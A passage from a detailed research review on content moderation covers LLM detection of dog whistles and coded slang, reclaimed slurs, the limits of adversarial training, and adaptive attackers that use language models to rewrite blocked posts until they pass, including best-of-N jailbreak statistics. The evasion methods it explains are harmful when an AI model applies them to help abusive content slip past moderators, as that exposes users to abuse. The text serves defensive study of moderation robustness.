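Moderators who know a term's hidden meaning still have to find the posts that use it that way. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used a language model for this in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*. They searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for the terms in a glossary of 340 dog whistles, which produced about seven million passages. Many of these used the terms in their ordinary sense. "Soy", for example, usually refers to a food, but some people use it to mock liberal men as weak and effeminate.

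The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of dog whistles, one term with its coded meaning, and about ten passages containing the term, and asked which passages used the coded meaning. They asked three times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. In a trial on 124 passages labelled by two researchers, GPT-4 was right about roughly 96% of the passages it marked as coded. The team then ran the method on more than 100,000 of the seven million passages and obtained 16,550 coded examples, which make up the Silent Signals dataset.

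When the researchers checked 400 of these examples by hand, only 85.3% matched the glossary. The figure rises to 89.4% if examples with coded meanings that the glossary didn't cover are also counted as correct. For instance, the glossary listed "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim dog whistle, but some Reddit users had begun to apply the word to liberals, so definitions go out of date just as lists of words do.

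Asking GPT-4 three times also made it miss more coded passages. That is acceptable for building a dataset, where a wrong example does more harm than a missing one, but a platform using the same method would let the missed posts through.

GPT-4 did much worse when the researchers didn't tell it which term to consider. On 100 texts, half of which contained a dog whistle, it correctly judged whether one was present 85% of the time but got the meaning right only 55% of the time. Gemini, which saw a few worked examples first, scored 87% on presence and 74% on meaning. The 62 crowdworkers who took the same test scored 67% and 47%, so a moderator without special knowledge is not a dependable fallback.

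Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the two methods still show the separate steps involved. Zhu and colleagues' program suggests words without reliably explaining them, and Kruk and colleagues' method needs an explanation before it can start, so someone has to find out what each word means before using the second method.

### New slang, emoji codes and looking up meanings

Newer models recognise many coded expressions without help. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky, of which 45% contained coded language. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 classified between 79% and 82% of the posts correctly. Two older kinds of classifier were right 68% of the time when tested on posts collected with keywords absent from their training data.

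The researchers then added a description of eleven ways to encode a meaning, including abbreviations, sound-alikes and emoji. An emoji may stand for the thing it depicts, for something a group has agreed on, or for a word that sounds like its name, so a bee followed by a leaf can spell "belief". With the description, the three models classified 83% to 84% of posts correctly. GPT-5.4 gained the most. It found 62% of the coded expressions, up from 48%, but the share of its findings that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Narrower descriptions from earlier research sometimes made the models perform worse than they did with no description.

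The annotators labelled whether a post was coded, not whether it was harmful, so a model that scored perfectly on this test would flag the person mourning a brother. Models also make different kinds of error. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports that, in a test on Chinese reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews, while Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision.

Cui and colleagues tried to keep a model up to date by letting it search the web. Their system, SeTox, picks out a term that may be new, sends it to a search engine, and uses the results to label the sentence and explain the label. They built it by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,595 examples. The table shows what share of 490 toxic sentences containing new Chinese slang each system caught, split by whether Qwen2.5-7B already recognized the slang.

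| System | All sentences | Slang Qwen knew | Slang Qwen didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| SeTox, trained without search | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| SeTox with search | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without search | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |

Most of the improvement over Qwen came from training rather than search. Search added 9 points for unknown slang but only 1 point for known slang, which is consistent with it supplying missing facts. Search also corrected explanations. For example, "ice deep underground" sounds like "mentally ill" in Chinese. Without search, the model flagged a sentence containing the phrase but took it to mean that someone was emotionally cold, which would have misled a moderator who relied on the explanation.

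Without searching, Gemini 3 Flash scored within about a point of SeTox, so for now search mainly helps a small model perform about as well as a larger, more recent one. Search should become more useful as the larger model's knowledge becomes outdated.

The test also favoured search, because Cui and colleagues accepted a term as toxic only if Google's results showed a toxic meaning. Every toxic term in the test had therefore already been explained online. Looking up meanings can help defenders detect a term sooner after someone first explains it publicly, but it can't help before then.

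SeTox wrongly flagged only 2 of 134 harmless sentences, which is encouraging. However, those sentences were probably built around harmless slang rather than harmless uses of the toxic terms. One toxic term is "Android", an insult for people the speaker considers low-class, and the result doesn't show whether SeTox would flag a complaint about an Android phone.

### Quotation and reclaimed slurs

As with quoted insults, blocking "the kettle" would also block a pupil who writes "Stop calling him the kettle". In philosophers' terms, this pupil only mentions the nickname, whereas the bullies use it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that classifiers that confuse the two suppress replies opposing hate, and that teaching them the distinction helps.

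Most of the remaining errors in Silent Signals were of this kind. In one, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned Congress in 2001 that people in the Muslim world feared the American campaign against terrorism would become a war against Islam. GPT-4 detected the coded meaning of "terrorist" but did not recognise that McKinney was criticising it.

Reclaimed slurs reverse the usual problem, because everyone knows the hostile meaning but only insiders know the friendly one. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the targeted groups labelled the posts, and the majority considered about 59% of them reclaimed. The systems' overall agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur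 that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, an open moderation model designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

Changing the written policy helped some systems but didn't enable them to recognise reclaimed use. When Chance and Chang changed ShieldGemma's policy to allow reclaimed slurs, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. Much of the gain therefore came from greater leniency towards any post containing a slur, which would also let more abuse through.

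The low agreement is partly due to the labels. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected them from 21 people for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and found that members of the same community often disagreed. Their agreement with each other was between 0.06 and 0.21 on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement, so no system could agree closely with all of them. Their decisions also depended on who they imagined had written the post, which a classifier can't take into account if it receives only the text. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the decisions people made when they assumed the author was an outsider.

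A site should therefore send posts that match a coded term to a moderator, as it should with suspected implied abuse, rather than remove them automatically. It can make that review easier by recording each term's harmless meanings, its suspected hidden meaning, the groups that use it and the date someone last checked the entry. A sudden rise in the use of an ordinary word can prompt a new check.

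## Why training against known attacks gives limited protection against new ones

Once a site knows about a trick, such as look-alike letters or a new coded word, it can collect examples and train its classifier on them. This usually works well against that trick, as it did for Perspective's byte-level model with disguised letters. Protection against other tricks is weaker. It is also harder to measure, partly because many of the "unseen" attacks in published tests closely resemble the training attacks.

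### How adversarial training works

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that is large when the classifier confidently gives a comment the wrong label. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on labelled comments. Adversarial training adds altered comments to them:

1. Developers train the classifier on labelled comments in the usual way.
2. An attack program takes toxic comments that the classifier catches and alters each one until it passes. "You are an idiot" might become "You are an idiiot".
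3. The developers give each altered comment the same label as its original, here "toxic".
4. They mix the altered comments with the originals and continue training.
5. They can then attack the retrained classifier and repeat the process, since most of the first batch should no longer fool it.

Training now looks for the classifier *f* with the lowest average value of

*loss(f(x), y) + w × loss(f(x′), y)*

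Here *x* is a comment, *y* its label, *x′* the altered version, and *w* a weight that sets how much the altered versions count.

The third step goes wrong if the alteration removed the harm. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024), one variant of the attack program replaced an insult with the word "child". A classifier trained on such a text with the label "toxic" learns to flag something harmless. Even when the labels are correct, a classifier may come to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse if developers alter only toxic comments, so they should alter some harmless comments too.

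Even from perfect examples, a classifier learns mainly about similar texts. After training on thousands of misspelt insults, a BERT-type model associates the fragments it splits "idiiot" into with abuse, but it has learned little that would help it recognise the insult in "You have the brains of a teapot".

### The gap between known and unknown attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced the term "unforeseen attack" in research on image recognition, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They meant an attack that a defence's designer doesn't know about and that leaves the correct label unchanged. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal credit them with the term and define it mathematically.

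In this definition, a threat model lists the versions of each text that an attacker could produce, including the original. The developers train against a source threat model, *S*, which might contain every version of a comment with two letters swapped. The real attacker uses a larger target threat model, *T*, which might contain those versions and all the paraphrases as well. The risk under a threat model is the average loss when the attacker always picks the version that the classifier handles worst:

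*L<sub>S</sub>(f) = average over comments of the largest loss on any version in S*

*L<sub>T</sub>(f)* is defined the same way for *T*. An attacker with more versions to choose from can't do worse, so *L<sub>T</sub>* is at least as large as *L<sub>S</sub>*. The difference is the extra risk from attacks that the developers didn't foresee. Collecting more examples of swapped letters gives a better estimate of *L<sub>S</sub>*, but it doesn't by itself reduce this difference.

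Dai and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. They divide the classifier into a feature extractor, *h*, which turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and a top classifier, which turns the features into scores. The limit is

*L<sub>T</sub>(f) − L<sub>S</sub>(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)*

The last term, *V(h, T)*, is the variation of the features over *T*. It is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of a comment in *T*, averaged over all comments. The other two terms are Lipschitz constants. The top classifier's constant, *σ*, is the most the scores can change when the features move by one unit, and the loss's constant, *ρ*, is the most the loss can change when the scores move by one unit.

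The limit follows from comparing the original comment with the attacker's worst version. Both belong to *T*, so on average their features are no farther apart than the variation. Their scores differ by at most *σ* times the distance between their features, and their losses differ by at most *ρ* times the difference in scores. The original also belongs to *S*, so *L<sub>S</sub>* is at least as large as the loss on the original.

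Suppose both constants equal 1 and the loss runs from 0 to 1. If letter swaps move the features by at most 0.1, the classifier looks stable to a developer who tests only letter swaps. If letter swaps and paraphrases together can move the features by up to 1.5, the limit on the added risk is 1.5, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't rise by more than 1. This limit also doesn't show that paraphrases will succeed, because the true increase could be 0.02 or 0.9. Dai and colleagues warn that their limits can be quite loose and may predict the real loss poorly.

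A more basic problem is that nobody can measure how far the features move over a set of changes that nobody has imagined. Dai and colleagues try to get around this with an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation over *T* once the variation over *S* is known. In the example, the rule might cap the variation over *T* at 15 times the variation over *S*. If the developers then halved the variation over letter swaps to 0.05, the variation over *T* would be at most 0.75, and the guarantee would start to be informative.

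Such a rule need not exist. If a classifier has a spell checker that perfectly undoes every letter swap, its features don't change at all under *S*. A paraphrase passes through the spell checker untouched and can still change the features a lot. Because the variation under *S* is zero, no multiple of it can be large enough to cover that change. Dai and colleagues prove that a rule exists for certain simple models and for numerical changes of limited size, such as small changes to pixels. They also measured variation in 315 saved versions of image classifiers and found that the variation over the larger set stayed below a modest multiple of the variation over the smaller one. All their main experiments used images, and changes to pixels resemble each other more than a misspelling resembles a paraphrase.

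### Too much practice against one attack

Image experiments from 2019 show that training against one kind of attack can improve resistance to new attacks up to a point and then begin to reduce it. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained models against images in which every pixel could change by a limited amount, then tested them on six other attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and image stretching. They scored the models on each attack, with 100 roughly meaning that a model resists the attack as well as one trained specifically against it.

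| Largest pixel change in training | Score against the training attack | Average score against six new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against moderate changes tripled the score against new attacks. Training against larger changes erased more than a third of that gain, although every trained model still did better than the untrained one. A developer who tested only the training attack would have chosen changes of size 16 over size 4 and gotten a model that did worse against the other six attacks. Text classifiers could behave differently, but their developers also tend to test against the attacks they trained on.

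### Tests that leave an attack out

Researchers can measure how far protection carries over to new attacks by leaving one attack out of training and testing on it afterwards. Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services did this with ToxicTrap, their own attack program. ToxicTrap ranks the words of a toxic text by how much each affects the classifier's decision. Starting with the most important, it misspells words or swaps them for near-synonyms until the classifier labels the text harmless.

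The researchers trained one BERT-type classifier of tweets on ToxicTrap's output and another on the output of five other attack programs. The table gives results for two versions of ToxicTrap that rank words differently. F1 and recall are averages over three classes (hateful, offensive and neither) on unaltered tweets.

| Adversarial training | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
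| None | 71–72% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| On ToxicTrap | 11–22% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| On five other programs | 6–8% | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The classifier trained on the five other attack programs, but not on ToxicTrap, resisted ToxicTrap best. This is weak evidence of protection against new kinds of attack, because those five programs already covered ToxicTrap's methods. Three of them swap words for synonyms, one changes letters, and one does both. Two of the synonym programs draw on the same collection of related words as ToxicTrap, and the program that does both also uses look-alike characters. Bespalov and colleagues acknowledge that the left-out attack may share patterns with the ones in training.

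The extra protection also lowered the classifier's average recall on ordinary tweets from 0.71 to 0.64. And adversarial training didn't always work so well, even against the attack it used. On two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's much larger collection of comments, training on ToxicTrap cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 60% for one and 72% for the other.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, ran a more informative test, though on spam text messages rather than toxicity. They trained a BERT classifier on spam with inserted letters and spam with invisible characters, then tested it on seven kinds of change it had not seen. Five resembled inserted letters, including deleted letters, extra spaces and swapped words. The other two were look-alike characters and control codes that change the order in which text appears. For three of the seven changes,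 the table shows the share of altered spam that the classifier caught.

| Change | No adversarial training | Trained on inserted letters and invisible characters | Trained on all nine kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Changed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The partly trained classifier came within 2.3 percentage points of the fully trained one on the five similar changes, but fell 19.8 points short on look-alikes. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over to other changes in the same class, but not reliably to changes in other classes.

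Their figures support a less clear-cut conclusion. Before any adversarial training, the classifier already caught at least 94% of spam with the five similar changes, so training had little room to improve it. Partial training achieved about two thirds of the improvement from full training for look-alikes and changed display order, but only half for extra spaces, which were supposed to be the easy case. (The test had only 300 messages, so the difference for extra spaces amounts to about seven.) Training on invisible characters may have prepared the classifier for look-alikes, since both fill a text with unfamiliar codes. Even so, a fifth of the spam with look-alikes got through after partial training, compared with one message in 200 after full training.

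The results were much worse in a test on toxic comments. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered comments from Jigsaw's data in nine ways. Some were familiar, such as repeating letters or replacing them with digits. Others replaced phrases with abbreviations, surrounded the comment with distracting words or added authoritative-sounding text to make it more convincing. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on one type at a time and tested it on all nine. It did well on the type it had trained on, worse on almost all the others, and no better than guessing on many of them.

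The two studies trained their classifiers differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Salman and colleagues added altered messages to a full set of ordinary ones, so their classifier kept its general ability to detect spam. Kang, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 2,584 comments that all had the same kind of alteration. A site would normally use the first approach. The nine types of alteration in the toxicity study also differ more from each other than those in the spam study, and training on repeated letters is unlikely to help a classifier recognise an insulting abbreviation.

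Results from computer security vary just as widely. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. Their detection rate was 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points higher on slightly altered attacks than on families of attack left out of training. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), by contrast, a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from left-out families with no false alarms. Those attacks all try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, so they may have much in common even if they were produced in different ways. A high detection rate on left-out attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones until someone has checked how much the left-out attacks differ from those in training.

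### The injury classifier

People can find failures that no attack program was built to look for. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people as attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to block the fourth if it introduced an injury. The researchers chose this task because ordinary people can easily recognise a failure.

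The researchers first trained a classifier on 166,210 passages from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier failed to flag. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier that included the new examples, keeping the total number of passages the same.

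| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attackers needed about twice as long to fool the final classifier, but the ordinary test showed no improvement. The test's 100,033 passages came from the same kind of stories and the same text generator as the original training data, and 2,447 of them contained an injury. The project's four classifiers missed two, three, two and two of these. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so even a large difference between the classifiers could have gone unnoticed.

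A bigger test would narrow that range but still wouldn't measure what an attacker can do. An ordinary test samples texts roughly in proportion to how often they occur, whereas an attacker looks for the rare ones that pass. If one passage in a million fools a classifier, a test of 100,000 will probably contain none of them. Someone who can find such a passage in 26 minutes can do so again the next day and, on a social network, can share it with others. The low miss rate also depended on very strict thresholds. All four classifiers used them and blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, which few comment sections would accept.

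The doubled times don't measure protection against a new kind of attack either, because both attack methods were covered in the final classifier's training, which included passages that contractors wrote with and without the tool. Training on one method did give some protection against another, since finding a failure with the tool also took longer against classifiers trained only on the earlier rounds. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the different attacks exploited some of the same weaknesses. They also found that passages written to fool the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as well. The training had apparently removed some weaknesses but left others that were there from the start.

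### How Redwood revised its claims

Redwood later judged its first announcement too positive. In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a system that never let an injury through. Adversarial training had neither lowered the failure rate on randomly chosen passages nor eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character plainly dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the passage to get through.

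The post also says the team suspected that the times doubled because the classifier had largely learned to recognise passages made with their methods and be cautious about them, without understanding injuries any better. A toxicity classifier could likewise learn to recognise the output of an attack program. It would then score well against that program but gain little protection against a person who writes differently.

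The classifier seems to have hardly learned the examples. In a follow-up check with an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the very strict one, it classified more than 99% of a separate set of tool-made passages as harmless, although most contained injuries. The model had only 304 million parameters and may have been too small to learn much from about 6,000 difficult examples.

The team's choices could explain the poor results, so they did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. They had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, which encouraged borderline passages instead of blatant ones. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting passages with the final tool, so contractors could keep reusing a tactic that worked. dmz suggests rewarding people for the worst failures they find and retraining after each of many small batches. A moderation team could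 adopt both ideas, but new examples would still reflect the habits of the people it hires.

### Training on many attacks at once

Defenders can train on many attacks instead of just one, which clearly helps against the attacks they include. When Kang, Miao and colleagues trained a classifier on all nine of their alterations together, it averaged about 86% accuracy, compared with 65% for Perspective, which had no special training on them. Since all nine were in the training data, the 86% doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one.

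In the image study, Kang, Sun and colleagues also trained models against two kinds of pixel change at once, which took twice as much computing as training against one. The best average score against the six new attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9. The two kinds of pixel change are closely related, so the second may have added little. Training a text classifier against another program that generates typos would probably be similarly wasteful, while adding mixed languages or implied insults would at least expose it to different kinds of evasion.

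Training on more artificial examples can also make a classifier worse at handling what people really write. Kang, Miao and colleagues tested their system, which learns new alterations one after another, on comments written and disguised by people. It did better when trained on 20% to 60% of their artificial examples than on all of them, which they attribute to the artificial alterations being more extreme than the real ones. Fine-tuning on real moderation data avoids that mismatch, and continual retraining can add new tricks as they appear, but both methods need someone to notice each trick first.

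### Making the classifier steadier

Other remedies try to make the classifier less sensitive to changes in general. Variation regularisation follows directly from the mathematical limit. During training, it adds a penalty for the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an input in *S*:

*training loss = worst loss over S + λ × largest feature distance over S*

A larger *λ* makes the penalty stronger. If an expansion function exists, features that change less under the known attack should also change less under some unknown ones.

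Dai and colleagues tested the penalty on small photographs in ten categories. They trained a model against limited changes to the pixels, then allowed the attacker to warp the image as well. Under this broader attack, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. When the attacker could choose among all the attacks in the test, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.3% to 11.8%, but the model still misclassified nearly nine images in ten. A larger model lost 13 points of accuracy on unaltered images. A moderation system that lost as much on ordinary comments would be hard to use.

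The method is also harder to apply to text. A program can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect on the loss, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word such as "idiot". Some researchers therefore shift the features directly instead of changing the words. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls such shifts very crude substitutes for real rewording, because a small shift in the features need not match any sentence with the same meaning. Its detector is instead trained on paraphrases written by a large language model. These cover more realistic changes, but training on them still only adds paraphrasing to the set of known attacks.

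Random variation during training, with no attacker involved, also helped in the image study. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each picture, raised the average score against new attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. This was less than half of what adversarial training achieved at its best, but that training lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points. A comparable method for text would need random changes that preserve meaning, which are harder to produce than random changes to a photograph.

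A site can also combine several classifiers that read text in different ways, since one may catch a disguise that another misses. Salman and colleagues found that models without adversarial training differed greatly in which disguises they caught. BERT caught 94% of spam with extra spaces but 41% of spam with look-alikes. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, caught 50% of the spam with extra spaces and 72% of the spam with look-alikes. The best protection came from a group of classifiers that included an adversarially trained one and flagged a message even when only a minority of the group classified it as spam. This group also gave considerable protection against attacks outside the training data.

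This rule flags every comment that either model flags, so it combines their false alarms as well as their correct detections. BERT wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate messages and the LSTM 2.9%. At those rates, on the hypothetical site with 980,000 harmless comments, BERT alone would produce about 2,900 false flags, and the combined rule would produce at least 28,000.

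## Testing a classifier against an attacker who adapts to its decisions

Most published attack success rates come from fixed test sets. Researchers alter some comments in advance, submit each one once and count how many pass. If a site blocks someone's comment, they can reword it and try again, so a classifier in real use may face ten versions of a comment that a test would include only once.

### Ten tries instead of one

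Suppose each rewrite of a toxic comment passes with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so at least one passes with probability

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>*

If each attempt has a 20% chance of evading the classifier, a fixed test measures an attack success rate of 20%. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once about 89% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

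This overstates the danger if some comments are much harder to disguise than others, since many of the extra tries then go to comments that hardly ever pass. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe such differences with a Beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give a harmful answer, but the arithmetic also works for comments. The average chance of passing is α/(α + β), and all *k* attempts on a randomly chosen comment fail with probability

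*β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)*

With α = 0.4 and β = 1.6, the average is still 0.2, but more than a third of comments have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing. The table compares this case with two extremes.

| Assumption | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comment is equally easy to disguise | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Difficulty varies (α = 0.4, β = 1.6) | 20% | 58% | 82% |
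| A fifth of comments always pass, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A test with one attempt per comment can't distinguish these cases, and it can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method in the study did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Testers can estimate the effect of repeated attempts without running thousands of them. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

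Attempts on the same comment can also fail together. Ten versions that differ only by a comma are little better than one, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues more generally that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different.

Learning from feedback has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of passing stays at 5%, ten tries succeed 40% of the time. If each block teaches the attacker enough to add five percentage points to the next attempt, they succeed 97% of the time. These figures are invented, but *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chatbots, where an adaptive attacker's first attempt did about as well as a fixed test and the rise came later. (Yang and colleagues' layout attack was different, since one attempt worked almost as well as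 three.)

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench*, which researchers at Alibaba published in August 2026, measures how much adapting helps an attacker. It uses 5,002 real posts that got past moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-services platforms until users reported them. Professional moderators labelled each post with its meaning and the method used to hide it. The posts are split about equally between abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures customers off the platform. Software sorted them by similarity into 229 groups of at most 25 posts.

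The attack works on a whole group at once:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the group, following one shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short written reason.
3. The language model compares each rewrite with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. The language model reads the decisions, reasons and ratings and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it raises the group's score.

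The score is the average of *b × c* over the group, where *b* is 1 if the rewrite passed and 0 if it didn't, and *c* is the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rewrite that passes because it has become harmless therefore scores 0. After twelve rounds, the researchers counted a rewrite as a success if it passed and *c* was at least 0.5 (a rating of 3 or more).

The table shows results for seven leading models. The second column gives the share of posts that each model missed before anyone rewrote them.

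| Moderator | Missed, not rewritten | Attack success after 12 rounds | Attack success, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
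| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

Most of the rise came in the early rounds. The attack succeeded most often on pornography, at 91.7%, and least often on abuse, at 62.5%. Abuse may leave less room for rewording because an insult has to hurt, whereas an advertisement only has to get its offer across. The abuse figure is more relevant to toxicity classifiers, but it rests on only 1,001 posts. The researchers also report the miss rate without rewriting only for all five categories together, so it is unclear how much of the 62.5% comes from adaptation.

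They then tried to strengthen three small open models by fine-tuning them on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, but rose slightly for the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. This fits the pattern that training on known attacks gives weak protection against new ones. The training may also have been a poor match for the test, because the models learned to answer only yes or no, while the benchmark requires a reason and a verdict.

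### How much the 80% depends on the test

The 38.4% applies only to posts that people had already disguised well enough to escape a platform's moderation, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary harmful posts that these models would miss.

The moderator models also had lenient instructions, which were to block a post only on clear evidence and otherwise pass it. This may have contributed to the rise to 80.3%, because rewriting makes the evidence less clear. The researchers argue that the instructions can't explain the rise because they were the same before and after rewriting, but stricter instructions might still have produced a smaller rise. They would also have led the models to block more harmless posts. *EvoHarmBench* contains none, so it can't show whether catching more harmful posts would have justified those extra mistakes.

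The attacker had an advantage over ordinary users because it received written explanations of why posts were blocked, which platforms rarely provide. It also tuned each strategy on the same posts it used for the final score, so the result is weak evidence of how well a finished strategy would work on new posts. However, the score is for a single strategy applied to the whole group of posts, and a person who kept the best rewrite of each post would do at least as well by the same measure.

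The choice of rewriting model made an even bigger difference. The main results used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refuses such work. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, they repeated the test with two other rewriting models:

| Rewriting model | Attack success, all posts | Attack success, abuse only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% | 24.0% |
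| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.5 did badly as an attacker because in 79% of cases it refused, wrote something acceptable or returned a warning. Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so twelve rounds of rewriting with Qwen3-32B achieved hardly more than leaving the posts alone, and twelve rounds with GPT-5.5 achieved much less. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the attacker and the moderator, and a low rate may only mean that the tester used a poor attacker.

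### Checking whether the harm survived

A language model also rated whether each rewrite was still harmful, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's judgements on 438 rewrites that had passed moderation.

| Model's rating | People: still harmful | People: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Still recognisable | 228 | 44 |
| No longer recognisable | 128 | 38 |

People agreed with 83.8% of the ratings that counted towards the attack's success, but they also found harm in 77% of the rewrites that the model had rejected. The model's ratings therefore hardly separated harmful rewrites from harmless ones. They were correct 60.7% of the time, while calling every rewrite harmful would have been correct 81.3% of the time.

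The check does not support the researchers' conclusion that their attack success rates are conservative lower bounds. If 83.8% of the counted successes are genuine, the average success rate falls from 80.3% to about 67%. Including harmful rewrites that the model wrongly rejected would raise it to at most about 82%. The true average could be anywhere between 67% and 82%, assuming that the results of the check, which covered thirteen models, also hold for the leading seven.

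The rating model received each rewrite alongside the original, which makes a hidden meaning much easier to find. People on a platform would see only the rewrite, so some of the rewrites counted as successes may be messages that few strangers would understand.

Errors like these matter more as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to be wrong. If a judge mistakes a harmless text for a harmful one 2% of the time, 100 harmless attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in research on jailbreaks. Of 6,642 chatbot answers that an automatic judge had classed as harmful, people considered only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. In a comparison of attacks, one that could make up to 10,000 attempts per request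 had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were correct).

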